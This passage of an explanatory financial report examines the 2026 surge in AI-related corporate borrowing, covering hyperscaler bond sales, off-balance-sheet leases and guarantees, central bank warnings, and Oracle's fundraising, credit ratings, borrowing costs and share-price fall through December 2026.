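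Morgan Stanley's June forecast was probably too low. EconoTimes cites a market estimate of $599 billion for 2026, published with a month left in the year. The Fed's measure had passed $570 billion by October, although the Fed may count some debt that Morgan Stanley doesn't.

All these figures are for new debt, some of which replaces old debt, as most of SpaceX's June bonds did. The Fed estimated that in October companies still owed more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing.

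Estimates of AI's share of the bond market range from 8% to 31%, again because definitions differ. The Fed's 31% counts all AI computing debt as a share of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. Vanguard's 11% compares only five companies with all US investment-grade bonds. The Bank of England's 8% compares the hyperscalers with investment-grade companies generally. It implies a market of about $3.8 trillion, which is too big to be the United States alone.

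### The biggest borrowers

Amazon had sold about $53 billion of bonds by July, according to Goldman, and by late October it was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer. Hyperscalers and data center developers together sold more than six times as many bonds as in the same months of 2025. They accounted for about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide, and their borrowing grew twice as much in dollars as governments' borrowing did.

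Estimates of borrowing by Alphabet, Google's parent company, conflict. Goldman put Alphabet's bond sales at about $20 billion by July. But Alphabet and Oracle together issued nearly $60 billion of debt in February alone, according to Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?*. Subtracting Oracle's $25 billion of bonds leaves almost $35 billion for Alphabet. Goldman's figure may leave out bonds in currencies other than the dollar. Alphabet's February borrowing included a rare 100-year bond.

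Goldman also named Meta as a regular seller of bonds for AI infrastructure, without giving an amount. The Next Web wrote in June that Alphabet and Amazon had raised more than $300 billion since November 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with Vanguard's data, in which five hyperscalers sold about $225 billion of bonds from January 2025 through July 2026.

### Why companies with plenty of cash borrow

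The hyperscalers' spending has grown faster than their income. Analysts expected capital expenditure by the five companies in Vanguard's data to reach $777 billion in 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025 and $241 billion in 2024. They expected $1.08 trillion in 2027. Few businesses could increase their operating cash flow by $361 billion in one year to match the expected rise in spending from 2025 to 2026.

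Cash from customers still covers most of the spending. If the five companies spent evenly through 2026, they spent about $453 billion by the end of July, and their $132 billion of bonds would cover 29% of that.

Borrowing also lets a company keep cash for acquisitions or a bad year and avoid issuing new shares. Interest reduces taxable profit, and a 30-year bond spreads the cost of a building over much of its life. Such a bond suits chips less well, because the company will still owe the money long after they wear out.

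The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years. The Bank expected outside investors to supply about half, mostly as debt. That outside funding would average roughly $500 billion a year, less than the Fed counted in the first ten months of 2026.

### What lenders can claim

The risk to a lender depends on who owes the money and what the lender can take if payments stop.

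| Form of debt | Typical lenders | Claim if payments stop | On the technology company's balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | A share of whatever the whole company can pay, usually with no particular asset as security | The full amount, as debt |
| Loans to data center developers | Banks, later often bond investors | The site and the rent | Not the loan; the lease appears when it begins |
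| Private credit | Private credit funds, insurers | Depends on the contract; often specific assets | Debt if the company borrows directly; often nothing if a separate company does |
| Debt secured on chips | Private credit funds, banks | The chips and often the fees they earn | Debt if the company owns the chips; a guarantee of someone else's debt appears mainly in the notes |

The categories overlap because private credit describes the lender and the others describe the borrower or the security. SpaceX's $40 billion deal in October, for example, used private credit to pay for chips.

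Once a data center is open, its developer can replace the construction loan by selling bonds that the rent will repay. Turning rents or loans into bonds is called securitization. Morgan Stanley expected data center securitizations to grow by nearly 50% in 2026, to more than $30 billion, according to Cambridge Associates. Private deals involve more money. Goldman counted nearly $200 billion of data center transactions in private markets between the start of 2025 and July 2026.

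Smaller cloud companies often have little collateral except their chips. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda have all borrowed against theirs, according to Material Tech's *Data centers the canary in the AI hype coalmine*. Used chips are poor collateral if many borrowers fail at once, because lenders would all be selling similar chips when few companies wanted them.

Chipmakers often reassure these lenders with a residual value guarantee, a promise that the chips will be worth at least a certain amount later. Suppose a chipmaker guarantees that a customer's chips will sell for at least $400 million in four years. If they sell for $250 million, the chipmaker pays the other $150 million. The guarantee moves part of the lender's risk to the chipmaker.

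### The $3 trillion that is not debt

In November 2026, the Fed looked closely at these arrangements for the first time. It examined Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and found that they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. Oracle's $260 billion would be up to about a quarter of that, although Oracle is much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

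It found another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and other contracts, including take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, so their other commitments were nearly four times that amount.

The two amounts are not equivalent, as the Fed warned. Debt is money the companies have already received and must repay. The $3 trillion includes rent due many years from now, counted at full value, and guarantees the companies may never have to pay.

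Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings. Most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4% was guarantees for other companies. This makes the total less alarming as a measure of hidden loans to others, since a company that orders next year's chips is partly planning ahead. But leases and orders are also firmer commitments than guarantees, so a company that has signed them can't easily cut its spending if demand falls.

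Nvidia's largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio that belongs to the energy developer SB Energy. Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or failed to pay its rent. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia's sales depend on AI spending, so it could have to pay just as its income was falling.

The Bank of England's total was just over $4 trillion, and the Fed's two figures add up to about $3.8 trillion, so the central banks broadly agree on the scale. The Bank of England's total is higher partly because it includes existing debt. It also covers a different group of companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, stressed that the total is the amount at stake, not a forecast of losses.

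### How one missed payment could spread

If an AI developer stops paying a cloud company, as some investors fear OpenAI might do to Oracle, the cloud company loses the fees but still owes rent and interest. A company as financially strong as Microsoft keeps paying both, and its shareholders take most of the loss. Its bonds may fall in price, which hurts any fund that has to sell them, but investors who hold the bonds to maturity still get their money back.

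If the cloud company can't pay either, the loss reaches the landlord. In the earlier example, the developer paid for a $10 billion data center with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of debt. Suppose $6 billion of that debt is senior, meaning those lenders are repaid first, and $2 billion is junior. The table shows who would lose money if the lenders had to sell the site.

| Sale price | Developer loses | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
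|---|---|---|---|
| $9bn | $1bn | nothing | nothing |
| $7bn | $2bn | $1bn | nothing |
| $5bn | $2bn | $2bn | $1bn |

Junior lenders charge more interest because they take losses before senior lenders do. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (investment funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses) are among the holders of the riskier slices of developers' debt.

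Banks could lose money directly and through other lenders. According to the Fed, the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, the separate companies set up for AI projects, private credit vehicles and electric utilities. Some of those borrowers are very safe, so the total is a poor guide to likely losses. A bank that has lent to a private credit fund could lose money if the fund's data center loans go bad, even if the bank made no such loans itself.

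The damage would affect savers differently. A life insurer's shareholders lose money before its policyholders do. An employer that has promised its workers a fixed pension may have to make up a shortfall in the fund. People with individual retirement accounts have no such protection, and many own both technology shares and bonds through the same funds. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* that the US government should keep pension funds out of speculative securities tied to data centers.

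Lenders can get into trouble even if no customer defaults. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (December 2025) reported that developers would need to refinance many construction loans in three to five years, when credit might be scarcer. A developer that couldn't refinance could fail even if its tenant paid every bill. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, warned that too much construction could leave some data centers unprofitable and bankrupt their owners.

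Barr argued that complicated financing could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which funds hold bad loans may pull money out of sound ones too.

### How central banks' views changed during 2026

Early in the year, economists at the Fed worried less about technology companies' debt than about high share prices (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*).

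Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that between February and May, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, all began to warn about borrowing that is hard to see. Some of this borrowing could already be measured. Moody's calculated that at the end of 2025 the top five US hyperscalers were committed to paying $969 billion in future data center rent, including $662 billion on leases that had not begun. The Fed's later figure for leases yet to begin is more than $1 trillion. It covers a slightly different group of companies, but rapid growth probably explains much of the increase.

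In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England wrote that AI companies' investment was growing at an unprecedented pace, but it saw little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other businesses or governments to raise money. By November, the bank thought AI investment might be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. In that month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought trouble in one market was increasingly likely to spread to others, although it said such spillovers had been limited so far.

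A deal is "circular" when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Fed's concern that such investments often accompany the guarantees on chip loans. The chipmaker can then lose its investment, its sales and the guaranteed amount at the same time.

The ECB was less worried about banks than about other lenders. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that banks might have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could still suffer through their close links with funds and other non-banks.

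Concern about AI also grew at financial firms. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 people at banks, brokers, funds and advisers, 87% listed AI among the main threats to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. Their concerns included share prices and AI-powered cyberattacks as well as debt, so the increase reflects more than worry about borrowing. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in November that its staff had begun modeling what might happen to the economy if AI disappointed, as well as more hopeful scenarios.

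### Why the risk may be manageable

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in August that he did not see a bubble. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reports that he was less worried about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were doing it. Those earnings are the best argument for calm, at least about the hyperscalers' own bonds. The argument applies less to Oracle, which was spending more than it earned, and hardly at all to small companies that borrow against chips.

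The Fed has compared AI data center construction with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to build networks before they had enough customers. It found that the pace of investment might soon exceed the earlier boom's. Until 2026, strong cash flow reduced the hyperscalers' need for debt. They are still safer borrowers than most telecom companies were, but that advantage shrinks with each year of heavier borrowing.

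Investors have also remained willing to lend. Oracle and SpaceX both received orders for far more bonds than they were selling. Large orders show that a company can raise money at the time, but they can overstate demand, because investors often ask for more bonds than they want, expecting to receive only part of their order. SpaceX's bonds fell in price within days.

Interest rates are a better guide to how lenders see the risk. In November, spreads on investment-grade bonds had hardly changed since the Fed's previous report, while spreads on junk bonds had risen slightly. Both were below their long-run medians. Lenders were therefore distinguishing somewhat between strong and weak borrowers, but they were demanding little extra interest for the risk of default, which leaves them little protection if they are underestimating that risk.

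Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that data center construction in 2026 was less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. That may not hold for long. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* estimated that data centers could need investment worth 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, more than half the housing peak. Households carried much of the housing debt, whereas companies with other profitable businesses are paying for a large part of the data centers.

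Customers want the computing power. Oracle's chips were almost fully in use in 2026, and it could raise prices when customers renewed their contracts. But some customers pay with money from investors, including the chipmakers and cloud companies that sell to them. Vujčić warned that this makes it hard to tell how much demand there would be without such deals. If investors stopped funding AI developers, cloud companies could lose customers just when they needed to refinance their debt.

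## Did Oracle keep to its June plan?

Oracle kept to most of its June plan, but not on debt. It beat its forecasts for the next quarter's revenue and earnings, left its capital spending forecast unchanged and raised the $40 billion it had planned. But it sold $10 billion of bonds in November, after saying in June that it expected to issue no more debt in 2026. Those bonds pay much more interest than the ones Oracle sold in February. By December 2, Oracle's shares were down 47% from June 10.

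### The quarter to August

Oracle published its results for June to August on September 10.

| | Forecast in June | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total revenue | 27% to 29% | 30%, to $19.3bn |
| Growth in cloud revenue | 58% to 64% | 62%, to $11.6bn |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $1.72 to $1.76 | $1.92 |
| New computing capacity | nearly 1 gigawatt | 850 megawatts |
| Share of the Abilene site delivered | 77% | 75% |

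Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.4 billion, after growing 93% in the previous quarter. Oracle delivered slightly less capacity than Magouyrk had expected in June, but almost three times as much as in the quarter before.

RPO rose by $26 billion to $664 billion, and Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts. In Oracle's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Maxson said the vast majority of these contracts were prepaid, used the customer's own hardware or had a similar arrangement. They will bring in no revenue before fiscal 2028.

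On the same call, an analyst asked about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Magouyrk said construction was on track at both sites, but New Mexico still needed an air permit for its fuel cells, and the plans for powering the Wisconsin site were still changing. He said neither site would affect the revenue or earnings forecast for fiscal 2027. In June, Oracle had expected customers to start using the New Mexico site in the first half of 2027, which falls partly within that fiscal year, so the forecast can't have depended much on it.

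Magouyrk also said that most of the GPUs in the renewed and resold capacity, which was priced 20% higher, were at least four years old. This is better evidence for a six-year useful life than the renewal figures from June, when he didn't say how old the GPUs were.

Gross margin fell, as Maxson had warned in June, but lower operating costs kept the adjusted operating margin at about 42%. Oracle's earnings beat the midpoint of its quarterly forecast by 18 cents a share, but it raised its full-year forecast by only 5 cents, to $8.10. Its implied forecast for the remaining nine months therefore fell from $6.31 to $6.18.

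The share sale may explain much of that drop. Oracle sold the full $20 billion of new shares during the quarter. Its market value on December 2 implies about 3.12 billion shares, up from 2.88 billion in June. Excluding the shares it sold in November, the increase is roughly 150 million, which implies an average sale price of a little over $130. At the June 10 price, Oracle would have needed to sell only 99 million. The extra 50 million shares would reduce nine months' earnings by about 10 cents a share.

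### Cash flow of $23 billion and a shortfall of $5 billion

Oracle's operating cash flow in the quarter was a record $23 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The company spent $28 billion on equipment, so its free cash flow was about minus $5 billion.

Customer prepayments made up $11.4 billion of Oracle's $23 billion in operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes. Without them, the total would have been $11.6 billion. That is still a 43% increase from a year earlier, when Oracle received no prepayments, compared with the 184% increase it reported. If those customers had paid for their computing in the usual way and Oracle had bought the same equipment, its shortfall would have been about $17 billion.

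Maxson put the net cash outlay for capital expenditures at $18 billion. That is about $1 billion more than capital expenditures minus prepayments, which suggests Oracle repaid some of the short-term financing from its manufacturers.

Oracle kept its full-year forecasts for both measures. It used 26% of the planned $70 billion net outlay in the first quarter, close to an even pace, although Maxson said spending would vary from quarter to quarter.

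### The October ceiling

On October 28, at an investor meeting in Las Vegas, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money from capital markets through fiscal 2030, and said it expected to raise half from shares and half from debt. The limit excludes refinancing and the $20 billion of shares Oracle had already sold, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*. Maxson called the new $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle".

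Oracle expected capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. From then on its growth would pay for itself, according to dpa-AFX's *Oracle peilt dank KI-Boom hohes Wachstum an* (2026).

Oracle appears to have enough money for fiscal 2027. In fiscal 2026, the June-to-August quarter produced about 30% of the year's operating cash flow, excluding prepayments. If that share holds in fiscal 2027, Oracle's business will bring in about $39 billion, which is $31 billion less than the $70 billion net outlay. Dividends and maturing debt would raise the shortfall to $44 billion. The $40 billion of new money would cover most of that, and Oracle would end the year with about $27 billion in cash.

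*Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that in July S&P expected a cash deficit of roughly $42 billion in fiscal 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast. Oracle would still have about $16 billion left in May 2027, a thin reserve for another year of peak spending.

The $30 billion forecast for fiscal 2029 is harder to meet. If revenue grows at a steady rate from $90 billion in fiscal 2027 to Oracle's target of $225 billion in fiscal 2030, it will be about $166 billion in fiscal 2029. The table shows how much Oracle could then spend on equipment and still have $30 billion left.

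| Share of revenue that becomes operating cash flow | Operating cash flow | Most it could spend on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 41%, as in fiscal 2026 without prepayments | $67bn | $37bn |
| 60% | $99bn | $69bn |

The share should rise as AI contracts make up more of the business, because much of their cost is depreciation, which uses no cash. But even at 60%, Oracle would have to spend at least $21 billion less on equipment than in fiscal 2027. In June, Morningstar expected capex to keep rising, to $150 billion by fiscal 2030. Oracle can grow that fast within its ceiling only if somebody else pays for much of the equipment.

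### The November sale

Oracle reached its fundraising limit at once. On November 2, it set the terms for selling 86.2 million shares at $116 each and $10 billion of notes, a type of bond. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* that this raised new questions about how urgently Oracle needed the cash.

Oracle priced the shares 11.2% below the October 30 close of $130.67, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). At the closing price, it could have raised the same $10 billion with about 10 million fewer shares.

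The total matches the plan from June.

| Fiscal 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares sold gradually, June to August | $20bn |
| Shares sold in November | $10bn |
| Notes sold in November | $10bn |
| Total, before fees | $40bn |

Shares supplied three-quarters of the money, consistent with Oracle's June plan, which called for at least half and left the rest undecided. On February 1, Oracle (2026) had said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion in calendar 2026. The total came to $70 billion, including February's bonds and preferred stock.

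Issuing the notes was inconsistent with Oracle's written announcement in June, but not with Maxson's looser version on the call. The announcement was only a forecast, but Oracle had made the same forecast in March, and bond investors had good reason to expect no new Oracle bonds before January.

Maxson said in October that Oracle needed up to $20 billion more for the rest of fiscal 2027. That explains the amount but not why Oracle raised it then. Oracle's latest accounts showed $36.4 billion in cash, so it could probably have waited two months. It may have wanted to end doubts about its funding, or feared that lenders would demand even more interest later. Officially, the money was for general corporate purposes, which can include capital spending, repaying debt and dividends, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026).

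### What suppliers now contribute

Oracle's ceiling applies only to money from capital markets, so the company can still use vendor financing, or credit from equipment suppliers. In June, Maxson said the short-term finance in her capex forecast did not include vendor financing. In September, Magouyrk described supplier arrangements that let Oracle pay for capacity as its customers pay Oracle. By October, Oracle's official plan included vendor financing, along with prepayments and customers' own hardware.

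In the earlier hypothetical five-year contract, if Oracle pays $10 billion for the equipment at the start, it is $7 billion short after one year. If the supplier accepts $2 billion a year instead, Oracle is $1 billion ahead at that point, before interest.

Vendor financing protects Oracle less than a prepayment does, because Oracle still owes the supplier if the customer stops paying. In most respects it is another form of debt. It can also make free cash flow look better, because US accounting rules generally treat later installments to a supplier as debt repayments, which free cash flow excludes. Oracle could therefore meet its $30 billion target partly by changing how it pays for chips. Ehsan considered financing the weakest part of the October plan, because these arrangements move obligations onto partners and make Oracle more dependent on a few large AI customers.

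On November 20, Oracle said that its vendor financing was "in place" and that any further talks with vendors were "just additional options". It also said that its ability to deliver on the OpenAI contract did not depend on those talks, and that media reports to the contrary were wrong. The statement shows how important suppliers had become to the plan, since in June Oracle had described its funding mainly as debt, shares and customers' money.

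### Credit ratings since June

When S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on July 9, it cited rising capital spending, an uncertain path to profit, fast-changing competition and dependence on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). S&P also said it had underestimated the cost of Oracle's AI plans, Quirke reported. S&P believed that about half of Oracle's RPO came from OpenAI.

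Moody's, by contrast, affirmed Oracle's rating of Baa2, two steps above junk, on November 2 and gave the new notes the same rating, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). But it kept a negative outlook. Oracle has therefore kept its promise of an investment-grade rating so far, although one more downgrade from S&P would break it.

Some critics think Oracle's debt should already be rated junk. Koharki (2026) argued this in September in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. Dubitsky thinks the rating is six steps too high and puts Oracle's debt at 9.3 times its earnings. Oracle's bonds and loans alone were 4.3 times earnings in May, so Dubitsky must also be counting other commitments, probably including leases that have not begun. Oracle must pay that rent, but the data centers should also bring in revenue once they open, which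 past earnings don't include.

### The cost of borrowing

The November notes cost Oracle far more than its February bonds. SpaceX's June bonds are a useful comparison, although both S&P and Moody's rated SpaceX one step higher than they rated Oracle in November.

| Approximate life | Oracle, February | SpaceX, June | Oracle, November | Oracle's increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.55% | none | 7.000% | 2.45 |
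| 5 years | 4.95% | 5.350% | 7.450% | 2.50 |
| 7 years | 5.35% | 5.650% | 7.850% | 2.50 |
| 10 years | 5.70% | 5.875% | 8.000% | 2.30 |
| 20 years | 6.55% | 6.600% | 8.650% | 2.10 |

General interest rates probably explain only a small part of the increase. SpaceX's ten-year coupon and spread in June implied a ten-year Treasury yield of about 4.5%. Companies with ratings similar to SpaceX's paid about one percentage point more on average, or 5.5%. If Treasury yields were about the same in November, Oracle paid a spread of 3.5 points. The Fed found that spreads on investment-grade bonds had hardly changed by November.

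The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default supports this reading. By November 12 it had risen to around 3% of the insured amount a year, according to Dubitsky, from about 1.41% in December 2025. If lenders could expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, sellers of this insurance would break even at 3% if the risk of default were about 5% a year. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers want a profit. But investors were treating Oracle as a weaker borrower than its credit ratings suggested.

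Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on the new notes, compared with $539 million at February's coupons. The extra $238 million is less than 1% of Oracle's adjusted operating profit in fiscal 2026, so the company can easily afford it. Higher rates would cost Oracle much more if it had to pay them on all its maturing debt, including $10.1 billion due in fiscal 2028.

They also reduce what a new data center earns. In the earlier example of $100 of equipment that lasts six years, borrowing at 8% would leave a first-year profit of $4.90 after tax and interest, compared with about $6.80 at February's 5.70%. If the equipment lasted five years, only $1.60 would be left.

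### From $201 to $107 a share

| 2026 | Share price | Change from June 10 |
|---|---|---|
| June 10 | $201.26 | |
| June 11 | about $184 | −8.5% |
| July 22 | about $125 | −38% |
| October 28 | $144.54 | −28% |
| October 30 | $130.67 | −35% |
| December 2 | $107.18 | −47% |

The shares fell most between June 11 and July 22, losing about a third of their value. Quirke linked the fall to S&P's downgrade and to doubts about who could afford the AI buildout. But the shares rose 2.7% on July 9, the day of the downgrade, according to Bolsamania. Either the news came too late to affect that day's trading or investors had expected it. Oracle was also selling its own shares that summer, and it had warned that this could push the price down.

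The shares rose after the September results. BNN Bloomberg reported that growth in signed contracts had outweighed worries about spending. Two weeks after the results, a source told reporters that Oracle had invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses delays outside a company's control, because power for a data center project was late. By October 27 the shares were at about $130.50.

Oracle's ceiling on fundraising lifted its shares 10.7% the next day. Ehsan wrote that investors welcomed the limit, and shares in other AI cloud companies rose too. Oracle's shares lost almost all of that gain over the next two trading days, before the company announced the November sale. Some investors may have guessed that Oracle would sell shares soon, since Maxson had said it needed the money within the fiscal year.

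The shares fell again on November 2, when Oracle filed its plans. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds*, took the drop as a sign that investors were growing wary of cloud companies' debt. The next morning the shares were up about 6%, which Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, attributed to relief that the fundraising was over.

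The shares closed at $107.18 on December 2, leaving the buyers of the November shares with a loss of 7.6% in a month. A judge let the bondholders' lawsuit go ahead that day, but the shares fell only 1.9%, and Ehsan thought investors already knew about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI.

Dilution explains only a small part of the fall since June. Oracle had about 8% more shares in December, but it received $30 billion for most of them. Its market value still dropped by $245 billion, from $579 billion to $334 billion, even though it had more cash from investors, had beaten its revenue and earnings forecasts and had signed more contracts. Investors had evidently become much less confident about the later years, or wanted a much higher return for the risk.

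Oracle is due to report its results for September to November on December 14, 2026. It has forecast revenue growth of 30% to 34% and adjusted earnings of $1.85 to $1.93 a share for the quarter. Even if revenue grows 34%, it will have to grow faster from December to May for Oracle to reach $90 billion for the year.
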